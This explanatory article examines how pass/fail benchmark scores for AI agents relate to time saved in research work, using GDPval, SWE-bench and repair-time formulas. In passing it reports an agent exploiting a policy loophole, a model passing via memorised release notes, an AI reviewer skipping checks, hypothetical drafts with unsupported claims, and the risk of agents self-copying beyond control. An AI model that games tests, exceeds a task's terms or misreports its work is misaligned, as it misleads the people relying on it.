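# Pass/fail scores and the usefulness of AI drafts in research work

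## What an agent's score records and what a researcher needs to know

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it run commands, edit files, search the web and carry on for many steps without a person directing each one. Companies and academic groups test agents by counting how many set tasks, often in programming, they complete. Researchers also use agents in their own work to write code, run experiments and describe results, and then have to decide what to do with the output. The percentage of completed tasks helps only indirectly with that decision, because an agent can do most of a day's work on a task it fails, or pass a task with output that nobody wants to keep.

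### How an autonomous evaluation works

An evaluation gives an agent a task with a fixed statement and a fixed standard of success. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, runs some of the best-known evaluations of this kind. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) lists what each METR task contains: instructions, a field for the solution, and a scoring function that determines success or failure. The agent receives the instructions and works alone, with nobody to answer its questions or warn it about mistakes. The attempt ends when the agent submits its solution. An attempt is one complete try by an agent at a task, which papers also call a "run" or "trial".

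A grader then determines the score. The grader can be a suite of automatic tests, an expert's judgement, or a rubric, which is a list of requirements that a person or another model grades separately. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of programming tasks drawn from real bug reports in public software projects. Its grader runs the project's tests, and a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any that already passed.

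Graders usually check what an agent did, regardless of what it wrote about its work. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript of an attempt from its outcome. An agent may announce that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The score also depends on the agent's harness, the program that executes the language model's commands and submits its work. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer-science research tasks, defines an agent as the model and harness together.

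A model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so evaluators repeat each task, ideally from a clean copy of the environment each time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) made about eight attempts per agent on each of some 170 tasks. Many of these tasks had a natural yes-or-no answer. Others produced a continuous score, such as the speed of a program, so the team set a threshold to represent human performance and counted any score below it as a failure. Each attempt was therefore recorded as a 1 or a 0. If an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts at a task, its success rate on that task is 0.75. Averaging over all tasks gives the pass rate, which is the share of attempts that meet every requirement of the grader. Kwa and colleagues weighted their average so that a large family of near-identical tasks would not dominate it.

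### Why pass/fail became the default

Early tests of code-writing models mostly compared the model's text with a reference solution. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) objected that two programs can do the same thing with hardly a line in common, so resemblance is a poor guide to whether code works. They published 164 hand-written programming problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, and counted a program as correct only if it passed the tests. They argued that programmers judge code this way too, since new code usually has to pass tests before it enters a project.

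The paper introducing APPS, an earlier benchmark, had reported a more lenient measure, the percentage of tests passed, alongside the percentage of problems solved in full, which it called "strict accuracy". Chen and colleagues kept only strict accuracy. They said the APPS paper had reported the lenient measure only to reduce statistical noise, because full solutions were so rare.

Low cost is a large part of the appeal of pass/fail tests. METR's *Research Update* on algorithmic and holistic evaluation points out that evaluators can reuse the tests on every new system, and that the tests run quickly and need no human review. Test suites are also more repeatable than other graders. A model acting as grader may score the same work differently on two occasions, and Anthropic advises checking it against human experts, who are slow and expensive. A pass/fail verdict is also harder to dispute than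 a report's score of 0.6 or 0.7, at least when the task is good, which by Anthropic's criterion means that two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict.

Pass/fail scores are also statistically convenient because zeros and ones from very different tasks can go into one calculation. Milliseconds from one task and prediction errors from another would be awkward to combine. Kwa and colleagues use pass/fail scores to estimate an agent's "time horizon", the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

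The grader's verdict can still be wrong. Anthropic describes a grader that penalised the answer 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…. Even a pass/fail grader that is always right discards a lot of information.

A pass/fail score doesn't show how close a failed attempt came to passing. An empty file and a nearly complete analysis both score 0. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a suite of benchmarks for research work, reports the share of test cases passed alongside the 0/1 score and notes that the 0/1 score leaves out partial solutions. The usual remedy is partial credit, a score between 0 and 1 for an attempt that meets some of the requirements. A pass/fail score also doesn't always reflect overall quality. On *FrontierCS 2*, a submission passes only if every metric reaches its threshold, so one submission can beat the human reference on the task's overall score and still fail on one metric,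 while another can score below the reference and pass.

A score also leaves out whatever the grader did not examine. Good documentation, to take METR's example, tends to go ungraded because it is hard to test for automatically. The need for automatic scoring also limits which tasks are chosen. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that most jobs do not consist of well-specified tasks that an algorithm can score, and that they tend to require dealing with other people.

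The time-horizon calculation also ignores how long the AI takes, as Nguyen and Fithian remark. It doesn't include any time people spend working with the agent either, because nobody works with it during the attempt.

### What a researcher does with the same output

A researcher treats the submitted output as a draft to keep, repair or throw away. Review time is the time a person needs to judge whether the draft is right and what is wrong with it. Repair time is the time needed to bring it up to the required standard, which depends on the job. In shared software projects, the usual standard is "mergeable", meaning good enough for the project's maintainers to accept into the main code without further changes. METR's *Research Update* applied this standard by hand to code that it had also tested automatically, and separately estimated how long a person would need to fix each submission.

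The researcher also lacks something that the evaluator has. Whoever builds a test suite knows, at least in outline, what a right answer looks like. Someone doing research often does not, because finding the answer was the reason for starting. The difference shows in pass@k, a common statistic for the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. An agent that succeeds on 75% of independent attempts has a pass@3 of about 98%. Chen and colleagues observe that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle who already knows the tests pick the best attempt. A researcher with three drafts on her desk has no oracle. She has to read all three, or choose one and hope. (The chance that all three are good is about 42%.)

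An invented example shows how much a draft's score can differ from its usefulness. A researcher has trained an image classifier with an extra term in its training objective, and she wants to know what the term contributes. The standard method is an ablation, which means removing one component, retraining with everything else unchanged, and comparing the results. She asks an agent to train each version from three random starting points, or seeds, so that any difference is less likely to be due to luck. She also asks it to report the difference in accuracy and write half a page about it. The job would take her six hours by hand. Suppose a benchmark contains the same task, and its grader checks for results from all six training runs, a difference within half a percentage point of a known reference value, and a write-up that states this difference.

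In one attempt, the agent adds one switch to the configuration file, trains all six models, reports the difference and its spread across seeds, and claims nothing more. The attempt passes and the draft is usable. The researcher reads the changes, checks one result and copies the text into her paper almost unchanged.

In a different attempt, the agent gets the same numbers and the same score, but it has copied the entire training script and deleted the term from the copy, so she would have to make every later change to the model twice. It also writes that the term helps the classifier handle unfamiliar kinds of image, which the experiment never tested. The attempt passes because the grader has no check for either fault, but it needs substantial repair. She has to rebuild the ablation inside the main script and rewrite the half page.

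Now suppose the agent makes the clean change, completes five trainings and runs out of time during the sixth. One result is missing, so the score is 0. The researcher starts the missing training with one command, leaves it to run, and corrects two figures in the text when it finishes. The failed attempt still saves work, probably more than the passing attempt with the duplicated script.

In the last attempt, the agent added a switch for the extra term, but the training code never reads it, so the two "versions" are the same model. The draft still looks like the best of the lot, since all six training runs have finished, the tables are neat, and the text explains that the extra term makes no difference. The attempt fails the benchmark's grader at once, because the reported difference is close to zero and the reference value is two percentage points. The researcher has no reference value, so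 she spends an hour puzzling over the result and another tracing it to the switch. By then she distrusts the rest of the draft and does the job herself.

Two of these four attempts pass, for a pass rate of 50%. Suppose half of agent A's attempts are usable passes and half are nearly finished failures, while agent B alternates between the duplicated script and the dead switch. Both agents also have a pass rate of 50%, but the researcher would keep using A and soon give up on B.

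*AgentLens* (2026), which scores how a programming agent worked as well as whether it passed, draws a similar distinction. It labels an attempt a "Lucky Pass" if the agent passed by a poor process, and a "Partial-fail" if the agent stayed close to a process known to work but went wrong somewhere. Those labels describe how the agent worked, whereas the four cases in the ablation example concern what a person can do with the result. An agent that works clumsily may still produce a good draft.

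### Finishing alone, being correct and saving time

When people discuss these scores, they often fail to distinguish between whether the agent can finish alone, whether its output is correct, and whether it saves a person time.

Autonomous evaluations measure whether an agent can finish a task alone, which is the right question for some purposes. Kwa and colleagues were motivated partly by the possibility that capable AI systems could develop weapons autonomously or copy themselves outside human control, and assessing that risk requires knowing what an agent does without help. A researcher using an agent can help it, though. If she had looked in early and written "your switch has no effect", the agent might well have fixed the ablation in minutes. That would be an assisted success, a task that an agent completes after at least one human intervention, which an autonomous evaluation cannot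 record. In a January note on the limits of its time-horizon measure, METR (2026) states that its suite contains no tasks with several turns of interaction with a person. Other evaluations do score the interaction. *RealCLI* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work through a command line, scores task success separately from a stricter collaboration pass, which also requires the agent to handle every applicable exchange with the user correctly. An agent can mishandle an exchange by, for example, acknowledging a user's constraint in conversation and then ignoring it in the file.

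A grader's score only approximates whether the output is correct. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. By contrast, the ablation with the duplicated script passed even though its text contained an unsupported claim.

Even a correct draft saves the researcher no time if checking it takes as long as doing the work. METR's January note warns against assuming that people can delegate every task shorter than an agent's 50% time horizon, because some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating when reliability is critical and errors are hard to detect. The note adds that an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more labour.

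### Uplift

The benefit to people is called uplift, meaning how much faster they work, or how much more they produce, with AI than without it. Usage varies, however. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that the research organisation RAND applies the word to any increase in human performance from access to AI, that the UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to misuse by bad actors, and that OpenAI has used it for changes between versions of a model. The paper also notes that "uplift" implies improvement, though the measured effect may be zero or negative. When AI slows people down, the effect is called negative uplift.

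Measuring uplift requires people, and a comparison with what they would have done otherwise. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, define the change in completion time as

S = (expected completion time with AI allowed ÷ expected completion time with AI disallowed) − 1

If jobs that average six hours without AI average four and a half with it, S is 4.5 ÷ 6 − 1, or −25%. Becker and colleagues had developers list their tasks before a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed on each. Without such a list, a study might count lines of code or submitted changes, both of which can rise while the amount of real work stays the same. Their completion time includes revisions after a colleague's review, so repairs to a poor draft count against the AI. Developers could choose not to use AI even when it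 was allowed, so S measures the effect of having access to AI rather than of using it.

A pass rate depends on the agent and the set of tasks. Uplift also depends on who is working, how well they know the material and how quickly they notice a switch that does nothing. For this reason, METR's January note treats estimating research speed-up from time horizons as a separate measurement problem. Solving it requires records of how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking output and writing code by hand, from sources such as editor logs or screen recordings.

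## How to calculate the time a draft saves

To work out whether an agent saves her time on a task, a researcher needs its pass rate and five durations. Call the time she would take to do the task unaided H. If she hands the task to an agent, she first waits for the agent's run time, M, and then spends the review time, R. With probability p, the pass rate, the draft passes, and she spends a repair time F1 on whatever the grader did not check. With probability 1 − p the draft fails, and she needs a repair time F0 to bring it up to standard. Her expected time with AI is

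M + R + p·F1 + (1 − p)·F0

and the uplift on the task is H divided by this sum. An uplift of 1.25x means that the job takes 20% less time, or S = −20% in Becker and colleagues' notation.

F0 cannot exceed H if she throws a bad draft away promptly, because she can always do the task from scratch. If she spends two hours trying to rescue a hopeless draft and then starts again, F0 is H plus two hours. The time she takes to discover that a draft is wrong counts as review, not as part of F0, so a misleading draft can still take her more than H in total.

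In the ablation example, H was six hours, or 360 minutes, and both agents passed half the time. Suppose the researcher does other work during the agent's run, so M is zero. With the agent that alternates between clean passes and nearly finished failures, she might need 30 minutes to review each draft and 20 minutes to repair each failure. Her expected time is 30 + 0.5 × 20 = 40 minutes, an uplift of 9x. The other agent alternates between the duplicated script and the dead switch. Say she reviews the script in 30 minutes and the switch in two hours, an average of 75 minutes. She then needs four hours to rebuild and rerun the duplicated ablation, or six hours to start over after the dead switch. Her expected time is 75 + 0.5 × 240 + 0.5 × 360 = 375 minutes, so she would be 15 minutes faster without the agent.

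Under this formula, each extra percentage point in the pass rate saves (F0 − F1)/100 minutes. The saving is largest when passing drafts are ready to use and failed drafts are worthless, and it is zero when both take equally long to repair.

### The GDPval estimate

OpenAI published a simpler version of this calculation in September 2025, together with *GDPval*, a benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations. The tasks include producing spreadsheets, slide decks and legal or medical documents. For 220 of the 1,320 tasks, professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The calculation uses the model's win rate in these comparisons in place of the pass rate p.

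H averaged 404 minutes. The experts reported these times themselves, and other people in the same occupation checked them. R was 109 minutes, which is how long graders took the first time they graded a task, according to the monitoring software. For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes.

In the "try once" scenario, an expert gets one draft from the model, reviews it, and does the task herself if the draft isn't good enough. Her expected time is

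M + R + (1 − p)·H

This is the general formula with F1 = 0 and F0 = H, which means that a winning draft needs no repair and a losing draft saves no work. With GPT-5's win rate of 39.0%, the total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is an uplift of 1.12x.

In the "try n times" scenario, the expert asks for a new draft whenever she rejects one, and does the task herself only after n rejections. Her expected time is then

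(M + R)·(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p + (1 − p)ⁿ·H

The factor (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p is the average number of drafts she reviews, and (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that she rejects all n. If she never gives up, her expected time is (M + R)/p. Patwardhan and colleagues report the following speeds relative to an unaided expert. The "model alone" column compares H with M and leaves out review and quality.

| Model | Win rate | Model alone | Try once | Try n times |
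|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x | 0.46x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x | 1.28x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x | 1.39x |

GPT-4o has the shortest run time of the four models, but it is the only one that slows the expert down. Its drafts fall short so often that she usually spends time reviewing one and then does the whole job herself.

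Setting the "try once" time equal to H gives the break-even win rate, p = (M + R)/H. With GPT-5's run time, that is 113.5/404, or about 28%. The threshold is the same however many times the expert tries. With up to n tries, her expected time minus H is (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) × ((M + R)/p − H), which is negative exactly when p is above (M + R)/H. Retrying therefore enlarges the gain or loss from the first try, which is why GPT-4o drops from 0.87x to 0.46x while GPT-5 rises from 1.12x to 1.39x.

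The 28% threshold is only as reliable as the two averages used to calculate it. A different table in the same paper gives an average completion time of 9.49 hours (569 minutes) for the 220 tasks, and using that value for H lowers the threshold to 20%. Grading time is also a rough substitute for review time. A grader has to learn the task and read a competing deliverable, which the person who set the task would not need to do. But a grader can decide which of two reports is better without finding every mistake in either.

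### What the drafts are worth after review

The estimated time saved depends more on the assumptions about repair than on the difference between the models. The table below is calculated from the GDPval averages, with hypothetical repair times in every row after the first.

| Repair after a win | Repair after a loss | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Full redo (H) | 0.87x | 1.12x |
| None | Half of H | 1.41x | 1.71x |
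| A third of H | Full redo (H) | 0.84x | 0.98x |
| A third of H | Half of H | 1.33x | 1.40x |

If a losing draft halves the remaining work, both models save time, and GPT-4o saves more time than GPT-5 would if its losing drafts were worthless. There is no break-even win rate in this case, because even with a model that never won, the expert would spend about 113 minutes waiting and reviewing and 202 minutes making repairs, which is less than the 404 minutes the work takes without a draft.

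If losing drafts are worthless and each winning draft takes a third of H to repair, the break-even win rate rises to 42%, and GPT-5 falls just short of it. In the last row, GPT-5 still wins three times as often as GPT-4o, but its advantage in time saved almost disappears because a win saves only 67 minutes more than a loss.

In *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on measuring the time AI saves, Lijo (2026) assumes that repairing a failed draft takes anywhere from no time to as long as redoing the whole task, and finds that GPT-5's "try once" uplift could lie anywhere between 1.12x and 3.56x. At the upper end, the expert spends time only on waiting and review, so better drafts cannot raise the uplift further unless she can also review them faster. The lower end holds only if winning drafts need no repair, which is why the 0.98x in the table can fall below it.

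Patwardhan and colleagues collected some evidence on what the losing drafts were worth by having a second set of experts grade how bad each losing GPT-5 deliverable was. About 29% of the grades were "bad" or "catastrophic". The catastrophic ones, about 3%, were for work that would be harmful or dangerously wrong in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis. In about 23% of cases, the second expert thought the model's work was better than the human's. The most common grade, given in the remaining 48% or so, was "acceptable but subpar", meaning that someone could use the work although the human had done better.

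These grades fit poorly with the assumption that every loss means a full redo. If the expert redoes only the bad and catastrophic drafts and uses the others as they are, the average F0 drops to about 117 minutes and GPT-5's uplift rises to 2.2x. If she also spends half of H on each "acceptable but subpar" draft, the uplift is about 1.7x. However, nobody timed these repairs, and a usable draft may still take hours to bring up to the expert's own standard.

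The 23% is also hard to interpret because human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time on GDPval. At that rate, a second opinion would overturn many verdicts regardless of the work's quality. The team sought second opinions only on the losses. If it had also sought them on the wins, some wins would presumably have become losses.

The assumption that wins need no repair has less evidence. A win means that a grader preferred the draft to one person's work, and both may have contained mistakes. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) quotes a GDPval judge who highly praised one output but said it had "some minor errors to correct". Minor errors might take five minutes or an hour to fix. METR has estimated repair times by hand for code that passed its tests.

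### Win rates since GPT-5

GPT-4o is a 2024 model and the other three are from 2025. Win rates have risen a great deal since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5*, from April 2026, reported win-or-tie rates on GDPval of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The launch tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, don't include GDPval.

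How ties are counted matters more for the newer models. OpenAI lists GPT-5 at 38.8% for wins or ties and 35.5% for clear wins, so the paper's 39.0% probably includes ties. For GPT-5.2, the rates are 70.9% and 49.8%. A draft that ties with an expert's work is probably good enough to use, so counting ties as passes seems reasonable. A comparison between models has to use the same rule for both.

Run times may also have grown. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 worked more than 11 times as fast as an expert on GDPval, so M could be as much as 37 minutes, compared with 4.5 for GPT-5. If GPT-5.5 also takes 37 minutes and review still takes 109, its "try once" time is about 207 minutes, an uplift of just under 2x. Review accounts for more than half of that time.

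When the win rate is this high, the assumption about how much repair winning drafts need matters most. If losing drafts halve the remaining work, GPT-5.5's uplift rises from about 2x to 2.3x. If instead winning drafts need repairs that take a third of H, it falls to about 1.3x. The value of a failed draft mattered more for GPT-5, which lost most of its comparisons.

### What the formula leaves out

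The formula counts time from when the agent starts, so it leaves out the time a person spends writing the request. GDPval prompts contain the full context of the task. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 did worse with prompts that were on average 42% as long and left out details such as where to find data in the reference files. Under the "try once" assumptions, GPT-5 saves the expert 44 minutes per task, so she saves no time if she needs 44 minutes to explain the task properly.

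M counts as lost time only if the person waits. If the expert does something else useful during the 37 minutes GPT-5.5 is assumed to take, its uplift rises from about 2x to 2.4x, or less if she loses time switching back. Waiting time also differs between agents. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra used 24 turns per GDPval task at its highest effort setting, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 used 60, though the number of turns is only a loose guide to minutes.

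Calculating from averages also underestimates redo time when longer tasks fail more often, as they did on GDPval, where win rates were highest for tasks of up to two hours and fell as tasks got longer. For two hypothetical tasks of 100 and 700 minutes, with win rates of 60% and 20%, multiplying the average loss rate by the average length gives an expected redo time of 0.6 × 400 = 240 minutes. The true average is (0.4 × 100 + 0.8 × 700)/2 = 300 minutes. With 113 minutes of waiting and review, the uplift is 0.97x, not the 1.13x calculated from averages.

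The "try n times" figures have a similar problem, because they treat every new draft as having the average chance of winning. If a model wins 78% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half, its average win rate is 39%, but no number of retries will produce a usable draft for the second half. Patwardhan and colleagues point to an error in the opposite direction: second tries should go better than first ones, because a person who has seen a bad draft can write a better prompt and reviews faster once she knows the task. The AI would also look better if they had included the time someone would normally spend reviewing the human expert's work, and the possibility that this work isn't good enough either.

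Undetected errors are a more serious omission. The formula assumes that review catches every error, so a person who skims the draft gets a lower R and appears to save more time. Lijo imagines two analysts with the same AI draft, which contains two wrong figures. One analyst takes 34 minutes and fixes both figures, while the other takes six minutes and misses them. The second analyst appears to have saved 28 more minutes, but someone else will have to deal with the wrong figures later.

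Lijo proposes dividing the time saved per task by the number of extra errors per task, and reporting the result as the correction time per error that would cancel the saving. Suppose GPT-5 saves 44 minutes per task and leads to five extra undetected errors per hundred tasks. It then saves time overall only if an error takes less than 44/0.05 = 880 minutes, or about 15 hours, to put right. A wrong colour on a slide would take much less time than that to fix, but a wrong result that other researchers build on could take far more.

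Review time also depends on how reliable the reviewer thinks the agent is. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who checks for V minutes finds an existing error with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. If she knows the agent's true error rate and weighs checking time against the harm of a missed error, she checks for about 2.3κ fewer minutes each time the error rate falls tenfold. With κ at five minutes, that saves 11.5 minutes. The share of drafts that go out with an error stays the same until the agent is so reliable that checking is no longer worth the time, and then falls as the agent improves further.

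A reviewer who trusts the agent too much checks too little. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked financial figures in short company briefs. Thirty per cent of the drafts contained a planted error. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, the final briefs contained no wrong figures. When he told it that the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. Based on the times set in the prompt, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking and caused 135 minutes of later work per draft. Lijo cautions that the experiment is not direct evidence about people.

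### When the agent with the lower pass rate saves more time

Ranking agents by pass rate can put them in the wrong order when their failed drafts differ in value. In an invented task, H = 400 minutes, M + R = 100 minutes, and passing drafts need no repair. Agent A passes 50% of the time, and its failures are worthless. The expected time with A is 100 + 0.5 × 400 = 300 minutes, an uplift of 1.33x. Agent B passes 30% of the time, but its failures leave 160 minutes of work. The expected time with B is 100 + 0.7 × 160 = 212 minutes, an uplift of 1.89x.

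B could still be the better choice if its failed drafts were less useful than these. The two agents tie when 0.7 × F0 = 200, so B is better as long as its failed drafts leave less than about 286 minutes of work, which means a failed draft has to save a little under a third of the job.

A's user could also retry after the first failure instead of doing the job by hand. With up to four tries, her expected time falls to 212.5 minutes, practically the same as with B, and with up to five it falls to 206. These figures assume that each new attempt has the same 50% chance of passing, even after several failures. If A tends to fail on the same tasks, each retry on those tasks wastes another 100 minutes, and B remains the better choice.

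## When a failed attempt is still a useful draft

The work left after a failed draft (F0 in the formula) depends on why the attempt failed. Sometimes the grader is wrong and the draft is usable as it stands. Sometimes most of the draft is right and it needs only a limited repair. Sometimes the draft is wrong throughout, and starting again is quicker than repairing it.

### When the grader is wrong

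SWE-bench Verified takes its tests from the pull request (a proposed change to the project's code) in which a developer fixed the reported bug. Agents see the bug report but not the tests. The developer wrote the tests for one particular fix, so a different fix that works equally well can fail them.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 independent runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the audited problems.

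In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details. In one example, a user asked for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs, to read type hints. The developer's fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name even though the bug report never mentions it. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function therefore fails with an import error before the tests check any behaviour. The person who reported the bug could still use that draft unchanged.

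In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. For example, a developer of the mathematics library SymPy fixed three faults in one function with a single pull request, but the benchmark's description covers only one of them. Models often fixed the fault described and then failed the tests for the other two. Such a draft is complete for someone who asked for only that fix, but a maintainer who wants all three would still have to fix the other two faults.

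OpenAI audited only the problems that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the rest of the benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the total. It is also a share of problems rather than failed attempts, and an attempt at a flawed problem can be wrong on its merits too. Some attempts at flawed problems pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter name that the description didn't mention, and GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered the name from the project's later release notes.

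OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer programming tasks, and later audited that as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents and a researcher, who made the final judgement, found 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

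Some of these broken tasks can accept an incomplete fix, rather than reject good work, because their tests check too little. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent review did so in 4.1%. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had also reached 80.3% by then, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

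### Near misses in short programs

In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022) made an early case that failed code deserves some credit. The team, mostly at Microsoft Research, had five language models write solutions to problems from HumanEval, a set of 164 published by Chen and colleagues. They recruited 49 professional programmers and excluded three who had rushed and done worse than chance, leaving 46.

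Each programmer assessed 12 pieces of generated code. For each piece, they saw the problem, its tests, the generated code and a correct reference solution, but weren't told which solution came from a model. They first rated accuracy by judging whether the two solutions did the same thing. They were then told which one was generated, and rated its value as a starting point and the effort needed to correct it. All ratings ran from 1 to 5, with 5 on the effort scale meaning no effort.

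Programmers' value ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with low repair effort and 0.87 with accuracy, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Of the 290 pieces of code, 213 failed their tests, but programmers still rated 90 of those (42%) as at least "somewhat useful", a 3 on the value scale. Only 2 of the 77 passing pieces (3%) scored below 3. One of the failed pieces rated useful, a function that counted even and odd numbers, needed only a call to `abs`, which removes a minus sign.

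A benchmark can't ask programmers to rate every attempt, so Dibia and colleagues looked for a formula that could stand in for repair effort. They tried edit similarity:

edit similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer text)

The edit distance is the smallest number of single characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the generated code into the reference solution. They then combined this with the test result:

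hybrid score = min(1, PASS + edit similarity)

PASS is 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. Passing code therefore gets the full score of 1, and failing code gets its edit similarity. Suppose the task is to return the smallest number in a list `a`, and the reference solution is `return min(a)`, which has 13 characters.

| Generated code | Passes | Edit distance | Edit similarity | Hybrid score |
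|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return sorted(a)[0]` | Yes | 9 | 0.53 | 1 |
| `return max(a)` | No | 2 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| `return 0` | No | 6 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Edit similarity alone ranks the only correct program last, because that program sorts the list instead of calling `min`. The hybrid score ranks it first, but also gives more than half marks to `return 0`, which is useless as a draft.

In the study, value ratings had a correlation of about 0.61 with the pass/fail result, 0.48 with edit similarity and 0.70 with the hybrid score. The "14% stronger correlation" that Dibia and colleagues report is the relative increase from pass/fail to the hybrid. Squaring the correlations shows that the hybrid accounts for about 49% of the variation in the value ratings, compared with 37% for pass/fail. The gain comes from distinguishing among failures, which all get the same pass/fail score. Programmers mostly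 gave low ratings to failing code that looked unlike the reference, but their ratings of failing code that resembled it were spread across the scale, so similarity was better at identifying useless drafts than useful ones. Although edit similarity was meant to measure effort, it predicted the effort ratings less well than pass/fail did (0.48 against 0.62).

The study gives little evidence of how long repairs take, because the programmers only estimated the effort and didn't repair anything. They rated value and effort one after the other, which may have strengthened the correlation between the two ratings. They also had a correct solution on the screen, so they could find a mistake by comparing two short functions. A researcher with a failed draft usually has no such solution, and her draft may be hundreds of lines long.

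The 42% also depends on how the team chose the problems. They picked many on which test results and edit similarity disagreed, including cases where the code failed but closely resembled the reference. A random sample of failures might have contained fewer useful ones. The models were also far weaker than current agents, which may fail in different ways.

### How close agents come when they fail

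Agents work on whole projects and submit patches, which are sets of changes to existing code. One way to judge how close a failed patch came is to check whether it changed the same places as the developer's fix. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) does this for three agents on two versions of SWE-bench. Between 59% and 81% of failed patches changed the same file as the developer's fix, but only 14% to 27% changed the same function. Only 21% to 34% of successful patches matched the function, however, so missing it doesn't prove that a patch is far off.

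In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 16,758 attempts and got a more favourable result using a different matching method. On SWE-bench Verified, 60–69% of failed attempts by the five more capable models they tested, run in two common harnesses, edited at least half of the functions that the developer changed. On PolyBench Verified, which covers four programming languages, the share was only 21–33% for the same models in one of those harnesses. Most of the other failed attempts there missed the right files or functions altogether.

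An agent can edit the right function and still produce nothing worth keeping. Kim and colleagues sorted 914 failures from SWE-bench Verified in which the agent had edited the right function. In 29% of them, the agent had edited the right file at least three times, but none of those edits were in the final patch. Only about 8% were clear near misses, with an incomplete fix or a missed edge case. Similarly, *EviACT* (2026) classes 13.5% of 200 failed runs as partial repairs.

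In another 11% of the 914, the agent had written something close to the developer's fix and then overwritten it. Five of those agents had produced exactly the developer's patch, and all five patches passed when Kim and colleagues resubmitted them. Someone who reviewed only the final submissions would have missed these correct fixes, which appeared only in the transcripts.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, tested how much it takes to repair a failed patch. They studied 188 failures by four open-weight models on SWE-bench Pro. For each failure, they worked out what changes would make the patch pass and searched the model's written reasoning for false beliefs that had led to the defects. They found at least one such belief in 127 cases. They then replayed the attempt to the point just before submission, told the agent the correct fact, and asked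 it to revise the patch.

When the team corrected a false belief, the agent fixed the resulting defect 89% of the time. The median revision changed 13 lines, compared with 101 for the original patches. But when the team corrected every false belief in a patch, only 22 of the 188 failures (11.7%) became passes. Most of the patches had other defects, some of which the agents had introduced while editing, without any false statement in their reasoning. In the 127 cases with a false belief, the defects traced to it accounted on average for 40% of the lines that had to change.

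Those 22 attempts are assisted successes, but the assistance was expensive. The failing tests told the researchers where to look, and they still had to read each model's entire reasoning to find the belief that mattered. Failed attempts contained about 25 false statements on average, only one of which was typically behind a defect. (Successful attempts averaged about 18, so false statements alone are a poor sign of failure.)

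Some evidence also comes from engineers at Meta. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that repairs broken tests there. Engineers reviewed 1,285 of its patches over three months and accepted 31.5%. The team had scored the agent as pass or fail during development, but in a sample of 100 comments from engineers, 19 were about partly correct patches being useful. Some engineers said the patch had shown them where the fault was, and others accepted an imperfect patch because it improved on the existing code.

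These patches had all made the broken test pass before any engineer saw them, so a benchmark would have counted them as successes. They show that people build on incomplete drafts, but not necessarily on drafts that fail their tests. The comments also came from engineers who chose to give feedback, and nobody timed the repairs.

### What makes a failed draft repairable

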